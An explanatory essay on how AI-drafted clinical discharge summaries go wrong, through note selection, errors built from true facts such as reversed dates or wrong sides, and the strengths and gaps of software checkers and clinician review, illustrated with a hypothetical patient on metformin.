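Other software selects by date. In *Zero-Shot Large Language Models for Long Clinical Text Summarization with Temporal Reasoning*, Kruse, Hu and colleagues (2025) had models write discharge summaries for intensive care patients aged 65 and over who had stayed more than three days. To avoid overloading the models, they supplied only the last 24 or 48 hours of each stay. Mrs A has six days of notes, and her doctors paused her metformin on day 1, so neither window would include the pause or either creatinine result.

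In Bodanki, Capone and colleagues' evaluation of Epic's inpatient tool, the summaries drew on a mean of 5.8% of the available notes. The choice of notes therefore matters a great deal, because a fact that appears only in the unused notes can't appear in the summary. The figure doesn't show how much important information was left out, since hospital notes repeat one another, many are routine, and a few well-chosen ones may contain everything the next doctor needs.

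Repetition makes a large difference to which facts survive. If software picked 5.8% of the notes at random, a fact recorded in one note would have a 5.8% chance of selection. A fact repeated in k notes would have a chance of

1 − 0.942^k

which is 45% for ten notes and 83% for 30. Real tools choose by date or relevance, so these numbers are only an illustration. But an entry that clinicians keep copying forward, such as Mrs A's penicillin allergy, has many more chances of selection than the single letter that corrects it.

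Sending the whole record avoids having to select from it, but models tend to overlook relevant information buried in a long prompt, a weakness known as "lost in the middle". Kruse and colleagues concluded that models that accept longer inputs took in more of the record but didn't consistently reason better about it. Searching the record for relevant passages keeps the prompt shorter but can lose the order of events. A search for "metformin" might return "takes metformin twice daily" from an old clinic note and miss an entry that reads "diabetes tablets on hold".

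The models in that study had between 7 and 32 billion parameters and are now old, so the larger models that hospitals buy may omit less. A hospital could test its own tool by placing the same fact near the beginning, middle and end of a long record and counting how often it appears in the summary from each position.

### Wrong statements made from true parts

A summary can be wrong even when every date, drug and finding in it comes from the record. Suppose Mrs A's notes also mention pneumonia in the left lung and possible heart failure.

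| Error | In the notes | In the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Creatinine 1.1 on day 4 | Creatinine was 1.1 on admission. |
| Status | Metformin held on day 1 | Current medications: metformin. |
| Certainty | Possible heart failure | She has heart failure. |
| Side | Pneumonia in the left lung | She had pneumonia in the right lung. |
| Cause | Metformin held, creatinine fell | Her kidneys recovered because metformin was stopped. |

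All five drafts contain unsupported claims, but a program that only searched the notes for matching terms would find almost every word of the drafts there. The last draft also gives the wrong reason for pausing metformin. Her doctors paused it because weak kidneys clear it slowly, not because it had damaged them.

Half of the Heidelberg summaries contained a wrong date. The model gave the date of the first diagnosis as the date of the patient's first visit to the clinic, although the two dates matched for only two patients. The date of the first visit was missing from the data, and the model used it correctly once the team added it. The model had filled a gap, as GPT-4 did with the blanks in the emergency notes, but it used a real date from the patient's record. A third of the summaries also gave the wrong age, sometimes by several years, even though the data included the date of birth and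 the team had chosen a low temperature to limit hallucinations. The team suggests calculating the age in ordinary software before the model starts, which would be more reliable than any decoding setting.

A summary can easily lose a change of status because it takes two entries to describe. One Heidelberg summary reported an adjustment to a patient's blood pressure medication but omitted that doctors later stopped the drug because the patient couldn't tolerate it. The sentence was supported, since the adjustment did happen, but a family doctor who relied on it would have continued a drug that had already made the patient unwell. In two emergency summaries, GPT-4 similarly gave an interim plan as the final one. For one patient, it listed pending laboratory tests and psychiatric advice, which was the plan at a change of shift. The final decision was that the patient could safely go home.

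AI-written clinical text can overstate or understate how severe a condition is or how certain a plan is. In one Epic summary that Kahl and colleagues describe, a patient's "moderate" narrowing of the aortic valve became "severe", which could lead a doctor to treat it too aggressively. The only scribe error that Anderson and colleagues rated as carrying a risk of death made a plan less certain. The doctor had ordered immediate admission and an intravenous antibiotic for a patient with pneumonia and sepsis. According to the note, the doctor would consider admission and start antibiotics only if tests confirmed an infection. A prompt can help prevent such errors, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, where the planted diagnoses nearly always stayed "possible".

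Naming the wrong side was the most common hallucination in the thrombectomy-report study, and the models also often left the side out. The four models named the side of the reopened vessel in 54% to 64% of their summaries, and 21% to 30% of those statements were not completely correct. Each model therefore gave the right side in fewer than half of its 100 summaries.

The same models often left out complications. Important additional information, such as damage to a vessel during the procedure, appeared in 53 reports. Each model mentioned it in 13 to 20 of the summaries and got it completely right in 4 to 10. This may be partly because the models were trained on radiologists' own conclusions, some of which were incomplete. These were small models, but a reader of any summary that mentions no complications is likely to assume there were none.

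Invented causes often combine true facts with a pattern the model learned in training. *Clinical AI cough test exposes timeline reasoning failures* describes a test in which a patient's cough began before they started taking enalapril, a blood pressure drug well known for causing coughs. Some models still attributed the cough to the drug and advised stopping it. In Heidelberg, a summary presented the routine removal of a surgical drain as treatment for a lymph fluid leak.

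Errors like these may persist even when models have enough medical knowledge. In *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), Kim, Jeong and colleagues tested 11 models on seven tasks. Physicians who audited the remaining hallucinations attributed 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or time, rather than gaps in knowledge. If the same were true of chart summaries, adding reference material to the prompt would do little to prevent most of these errors. But the tasks tested medical reasoning and information retrieval, so the percentage can't be applied directly to discharge summaries.

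The percentage is also a share of the errors that remained after better prompting. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 30 of them about time or cause, and better prompting removes 55 of the others. Errors about time or cause would then make up 30 of the remaining 45, or 67%, without having become more frequent.

Studies also differ in where they draw the line between hallucination and omission. In another part of that research, GPT-4o had to put the events of a published case in order. One physician objected that it left out stomach surgery from six years earlier, which was crucial to the diagnosis, and labeled this "Other Unsupported", a category for hallucinations. A second physician objected that the timeline did not account for when two visits took place, and a third that it listed findings under the wrong visits.

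In *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation*, clinicians who compared 104 summaries with patients' records also found that the few problems mostly involved rare illnesses or the timing of events. The strict instruction from Liu and colleagues can address part of this, since it would rule out "because metformin was stopped". It would still allow "Creatinine was 1.1 and 2.1", which gives two supported results in the wrong order and would lead Mrs A's family doctor to think that her kidneys were failing.

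## Checks after generation, by software and by clinicians

Software can guarantee narrow properties of a finished summary, such as that every number in it also occurs in the patient's record, but no check can guarantee that the summary is right. Programs that compare the meaning of the summary with that of the record miss some unsupported claims and flag some supported ones. Clinicians who sign AI-written drafts also miss errors, especially plausible ones.

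### Copying sentences from the notes

One way to keep out invented sentences is to have software copy real ones. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes a system that answers questions about hospital notes this way. A model picks the sentences relevant to the question, then writes a short answer template with gaps. Ordinary software fills the gaps with the chosen sentences, word for word, and adds their sentence numbers.

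Each inserted sentence is guaranteed to occur in the notes. A plain text search can confirm this for every answer, so nobody has to estimate an error rate from a sample.

The template has no such guarantee, because a model writes it. In the paper's example, the opening line is "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and three copied sentences follow. Two describe a ruptured aneurysm and the operation to repair it. The third reports that the wound is healing well, so the answer lists a healing wound as a reason for the surgery. Kovács and colleagues acknowledge that templates can introduce subtle errors and recommend checking the templates separately. For Mrs A, a model could write the heading "Medications restarted" above a sentence copied correctly from her admission note, "Takes metformin twice daily".

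The guarantee also ends once a model edits the copied text. The task limited answers to 75 words, and the system had the model shorten any longer answers, so many were no longer verbatim. A hospital that relies on copying should run the text search on the final version.

Copying doesn't ensure that the system picks the right sentences. On the test questions, the system found 56.8% of the sentences annotators had marked as essential. The organisers' comparison system, which used a larger model and no copying, found 21.9%, so copying probably didn't cause the omissions. In development, a small classifier trained for the task found 91% of the relevant sentences, compared with 73% for the prompted model, but it also picked more irrelevant ones. That trade-off may suit a discharge summary, where a missing sentence can do more harm than an unnecessary one, but the development set had only 20 cases.

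### Tracing every number

A looser rule lets the model write freely but checks whether its numbers have a source. The bedside system in *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* has a model write three-sentence alerts about heart patients in intensive care who may be getting worse. Before an alert enters the record, a filter extracts its numbers and looks for them in the prompt, allowing for some rounding. If fewer than 90% of the numbers match, the software discards the alert and fills in a fixed template instead. Pierre Boulanger, who built the system, writes that this check limits fabrication but does not limit misinterpretation.

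The filter accepts a text if at least 90% of its numbers match, so longer texts with more numbers can contain more fabricated ones. It rejects an alert with one unmatched number out of nine (89% matched) but accepts one with one out of ten (90%). The rule is strict for the alerts because they contain only a few numbers, but a discharge summary with 40 numbers could pass with four invented ones. A hospital that used this filter on summaries should require every number to match.

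Boulanger tested the filter and a second check, which looks for format errors and forbidden words, on 180 alerts. The two checks rejected seven alerts, all of them wrongly. Four contained the phrase "white blood cell count", and the second check treated "white" as a description of the patient's race. The other three gave the forecast period, 12 hours, which was correct but missing from the list of permitted numbers. The alerts may have contained no invented numbers, so the test doesn't show how well the filter detects them.

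The filter would be weaker on a whole hospital stay, because the more numbers the notes contain, the more likely an invented number is to match one of them by accident. For example, "Metformin 500 mg" would pass if Mrs A had received 500 mL of fluid, unless the filter also compared units.

The larger gap in these checks is that they can miss misinterpreted data. In the version Boulanger tested, the software preparing the prompt labelled every change in certain blood tests as "rising", even when the value had fallen. An alert that repeated the label would have passed, because the filter compares only numbers. The fixed template could also mislead. In one example, it named a measurement that lowered the patient's estimated risk as a main reason for the high risk, and both checks passed it.

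Here is how each rule would treat four possible lines in Mrs A's summary:

| Line in the summary | Copied sentences only | Number tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Metformin was restarted. | Blocked | Passes (no number) |
| Creatinine was 1.1 on admission and 2.1 on day 4. | Blocked | Passes |
| Allergic to penicillin. | Passes | Passes |
| Current medications: "Takes metformin twice daily" | Passes | Passes |

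A stricter rule could require the test, value, unit and date to match together, which would catch the reversed creatinine results. But the software would then have to interpret each sentence to work out which number belongs to which test and date, and it could make mistakes.

### Checking claim by claim

Most checkers that compare meaning split the summary into atomic claims, search the record for evidence on each one, and test whether that evidence entails the claim. They then flag, delete or rewrite the claims that fail.

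Suppose Mrs A's draft summary contains "Metformin was held on day 1 and later restarted". The software should split this into two claims. It finds the day 1 entry and passes the first claim. It finds nothing for the second, which could mean that no restart is on record or that the search missed the entry. If it deletes the second claim, the summary is correct but incomplete. A better repair would add that no restart is on record, which the family doctor needs to know.

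*Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare LLMs with granular fact-checking and domain-specific adaptation* describes a checker that uses fixed rules to compare a summary's claims with the patient's record. It splits each claim into four fields: the subject (a drug, test or condition), the attribute (such as dose), the value and the time. It then finds the most similar claim in the record and checks for conflicts in negation, numbers and order of events, and for states that can't occur together. Two more rules check for omissions. One flags summaries that leave out a key treatment in the record, so it could flag a summary that gave Mrs A's creatinine results but didn't mention her metformin.

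The researchers tested the checker on 3,786 claims from 104 summaries. Their published rates imply these totals:

| | Checker passed the claim | Checker flagged the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 2,340 | 502 |
| Unsupported claims | 288 | 656 |

The checker therefore missed 31% of the unsupported claims, and 43% of its flags were false alarms.

The clinicians judged 97 of the 104 summaries accurate, but they were rating the summaries as the model wrote them. The checker only labels claims and doesn't correct them, so this result isn't evidence that the checker works. It is also hard to reconcile with the totals above, which come to about nine unsupported claims per summary, especially since 65 of the 97 summaries received the top score, defined as fully supported. Perhaps the clinicians were more lenient when they rated whole summaries, or perhaps the claim labels also counted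 omissions.

### What a miss rate leaves behind

At these rates, if five of a summary's 60 claims were unsupported (close to the lower estimate for Epic's inpatient tool), the checker would catch 3.5 of the five on average and miss 1.5. It would also flag about ten of the 55 supported claims, so a doctor would see about 13 flags, three or four of them on unsupported claims.

If the misses are independent, the chance of catching all five is

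0.695⁵ ≈ 0.16

so 84% of such summaries would still contain an unsupported claim after the doctor had corrected every flagged error. For 95% of them to be clean, the checker would have to catch about 99% of unsupported claims.

Automatic deletion would do more harm because it would remove the ten supported claims along with the unsupported ones. The supported claims lost could include "Metformin was held on day 1".

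### A language model as the checker

A language model, rather than fixed rules, can make the comparison. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check 70 outputs from Scout, Duke's chart search tool. GPT-4.1 flagged 51 errors, and 47 of the outputs had none.

The team then checked every claim in five outputs by hand. GPT-4.1 had passed 170 of the 187 claims, all correctly. It had flagged the other 17, but 11 of those were supported. Sometimes it had missed evidence that Scout cited, and sometimes it had marked a fair paraphrase as an error. Of the other six, two were true but lacked a proper citation. The errors included outdated information that newer notes contradicted and symptoms listed under the wrong heading.

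GPT-4.1 agreed with the human reviewers on 94% of the claims, yet 65% of its flags were wrong. Errors were rare, so although it wrongly flagged only 11 of the 181 supported claims, those made up most of its 17 flags. A hospital should therefore ask a supplier what proportion of its checker's flags are correct, as well as how often the checker agrees with doctors overall.

The check caught all six unsupported claims, but with so few claims, a checker that missed 39% of errors would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. The five outputs also weren't typical, since they averaged 3.4 flags each, compared with 0.7 across all 70.

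Detection rates can be higher because the test errors are easier to find. *CuraView* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that organises a patient's record as a network of linked facts, then grades each sentence of a discharge summary from strongly supported to directly contradicted. On 1,103 sentences from 50 patients, it caught 90.9% of the contradictions, and 76.5% of its contradiction flags were correct. Software had created the errors by altering real text, for example by changing a dose of aspirin from 81 mg to 325 mg. An altered dose conflicts with a specific entry in the record. A statement such as "Metformin was restarted" would probably be graded as unsupported instead, and the 90.9% doesn't cover that grade.

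### Rewriting what the checker flags

Some systems have a model correct the flagged text. *AgenticSum* first shortens the notes to the sentences that score highest for importance, then drafts a summary, checks each sentence with two tests and rewrites the doubtful ones. In one test, a model judges whether the notes entail the sentence. The other measures attention, the weights that set how strongly each earlier token influences the next one. The system treats a sentence as doubtful if little of that weight fell on the notes while the model was writing it.

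The attention test could easily miss an invented restart of metformin, because a model may give great weight to the entries about metformin and still write "restarted". The entailment test would have to detect the error.

The design also limits what rewriting can achieve. The entailment test uses the full notes, but the model that rewrites the summary receives only the shortened ones. If the shortening removed Mrs A's day 1 entry, the rewritten summary can't include it. The process ends when a round of checking flags nothing new, so a flagged sentence that the model did not change can remain in the final summary.

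Twenty-three people compared *AgenticSum*'s first drafts with its rewritten summaries for three clinical notes. On a scale where 5 means severe hallucination, the first drafts averaged between 3.7 and 4.1, and the rewritten summaries between 1.9 and 2.1. The raters largely agreed, but few had medical degrees. Three notes are also too few to show how the system performs on others, and all three first drafts contained errors. An automated judge's scores for summaries of hospital records differed much less, at 1.88 for *AgenticSum* and 2.11 for a plain Llama model.

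Another approach uses the corrections to train the model. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B write plain-language summaries for patients, using data from the earlier study by Hegselmann and colleagues. A detector marked doubtful passages and the model revised them, sometimes over several rounds. They then paired each original draft with its revision and trained the model to give the revision a higher probability. Unlike lowering the temperature, this training can change which word is most probable.

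Two clinicians, who didn't know which method had produced each summary, marked the errors:

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Revision without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revision with a detector that matches medical terms | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revision with a detector based on a prompted model | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Training on doctors' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
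| Training on pairs of drafts and revisions | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Asking the model to revise its own draft without a detector didn't reduce the total number of errors. With the better detector, the total fell from 29 to 22, which could easily be chance. The fall to 15 after training on pairs is more convincing, though still borderline if each error is independent. Training on doctors' summaries almost doubled the errors, which fits the earlier finding that such training teaches a model to add details the notes lack.

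Training on pairs reduced only unsupported additions, while contradictions stayed at eight. The reason is unclear, because revision with the same term-matching detector had left only one contradiction. The improvement also varied between models. Errors fell from 26 to 13 for a smaller Llama model, but only from 15 to 13 for Google's Gemma.

Clinicians rated the trained Llama 3.1 model's summaries higher for relevance than the originals, so the model probably didn't reduce errors just by leaving out important content, though Seethakantha and colleagues didn't count omissions. Their training makes errors less likely but doesn't check the finished text, so a hospital would still need another safeguard for each summary.

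### Drafts compared with doctors' summaries

In most hospitals that safeguard is a clinician, who reads, edits and signs the draft. How much the clinician needs to correct depends partly on the quality of the draft, and some studies have found AI drafts better than what doctors write.

*AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports the largest comparison, of 649 summaries by clinicians and 645 by GPT-4o mini, from admissions to five London hospital sites in 2022 and 2023. Practising physicians judged the summaries against the full records. The probability that they would sign a summary with few or no edits was 22.2 percentage points higher for the model's drafts. They also rated the drafts higher for accuracy, completeness, tone and clarity.

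The physicians also scored the potential harm from missing or incorrect information. In the clinical part of the summary, 26.2% of the drafts and 45.1% of the clinicians' versions scored 3 or higher. For follow-up actions and plans, the figures were 26.8% and 51.5%.

These results are strong evidence that doctors' summaries are a low standard to beat, but weaker evidence that the drafts are safe, since more than a quarter still scored 3 or higher. Despite the word "trial" in the headline, the physicians reviewed old cases, and nobody used the drafts to care for patients. The patients had a median stay of three days, so their records were probably easier to summarise than those of patients with long, complicated stays. The comparison may also have been unfair to the clinicians, because a reviewer who has only the record can't confirm what a clinician learned in person.

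The Stanford pilot described earlier, published in May 2026, tested drafts in daily work. It found 88 of 100 summaries harmless, but because the sample was small, the true share with some potential for harm could be from about 6% to 20%.

### What clinicians change and what they miss

Editing a good AI draft can make it worse in some ways. JUCM, an urgent care journal, describes a South Korean study in which six emergency physicians wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand, then edited AI drafts for the same cases. Other physicians scored each version from 1 to 5. The edited drafts scored higher than the handwritten notes for completeness (4.23 vs 4.03), correctness (4.38 vs 4.20) and clinical usefulness (4.17 vs 3.85). But the unedited drafts scored highest for completeness, at 4.34.

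The physicians wrote up each case by hand before they saw its draft, which favoured the edited drafts over the handwritten notes. That order doesn't explain why editing lowered completeness. Perhaps the physicians cut details that they considered unimportant but the assessors considered important.

A trial in a paediatric emergency department shows which errors reviewers catch. In *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), researchers randomly assigned 153 children to receive either a conventional discharge document or one drafted by a model and reviewed by a clinician. The analysis covered 117 of the children, including 58 with AI drafts, and clinicians edited 48 of those drafts.

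| Error in the draft | Number | Corrected by clinicians | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 (82%) | 4 |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 (27%) | 16 |

The counts are small, but the gap between 82% and 27% is too large to plausibly be due to chance. It is also consistent with how people read. An added diagnosis or appointment stands out to a clinician who has just seen the child, but a wrongly expanded abbreviation appears where the reader expects a medical term and often sounds right.

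A doctor might write "metformin, d/c" in Mrs A's notes, where "d/c" can mean either "discontinued" or "discharge". If the doctor meant "discontinued", a draft that expanded the note to "metformin at discharge" would list a drug the doctor had stopped, and its wording would give the reviewer no reason to check the notes.

In the same trial, none of the final physician-facing records contained a discrepancy that assessors rated as seriously consequential. With 58 AI-drafted records, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as about 5% (the 95% upper confidence limit, by the rule of three). Families understood their child's discharge information about equally well in both groups. The trial took place at a single hospital and didn't measure the children's health afterwards.

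The number of edits is a poor guide to how many errors remain. In the NYU comparison of hospital course summaries for 100 admissions, the model's versions needed less editing despite having more errors. A draft can need few edits because it reads well. In the paediatric trial, 83% of drafts received edits, yet most of the wrong expansions survived. Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the signed records to find the errors that remain, which would work as long as the auditors also have the original notes.

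### Time to check

Reviewers find more errors when they have time and can see the sources. In the randomised part of the Scout study, 20 clinicians and other staff each did five cases with Scout and five with the ordinary record system, in tasks such as preparing cases for a cancer meeting. When using Scout, they had to verify their work, and Scout linked each claim to the passage it came from.

The tasks took an average of 6.0 minutes with Scout and 9.7 without it. Senior physicians, who didn't know which method each participant had used, scored the results from 0 to 10. With Scout, accuracy scores were 0.20 points higher, which could be chance, and completeness scores were 0.84 points higher. This is the best evidence here that a person and a model can save time together without losing quality, but participants knew that someone would grade their work, and a busy doctor may check less carefully.

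Participants also rated their own performance slightly lower with Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of information they find themselves. Some doubt may help prevent over-reliance, in which a reviewer stops checking a tool that is usually right. If only one draft in 20 contained a serious error, a doctor could sign several drafts a day for a week without encountering such an error, and would see less and less reason to open the notes.

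Software and clinicians can each catch some errors that the other misses. In the 60-claim example, the rule-based checker left 1.5 unsupported claims on average. If clinicians then caught 82% of those, as they did with unsupported additions, about 0.3 would remain. If they caught 27%, as they did with abbreviations, about 1.1 would remain. Both figures assume that the claims the software misses are no harder for clinicians to spot than other errors. That is probably optimistic, since a plausible error can get past both.

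A hospital could measure the combined rate by planting known errors in test drafts, running the checker and asking doctors to review the results under ordinary time pressure. It should plant several kinds of error, including wrong abbreviations, swapped dates and omissions, and count each kind separately.

For Mrs A, a checker could help most by noting beside the metformin sentence that no entry records a restart. Before signing, the discharging doctor could ask the nurse whether Mrs A has been taking metformin.
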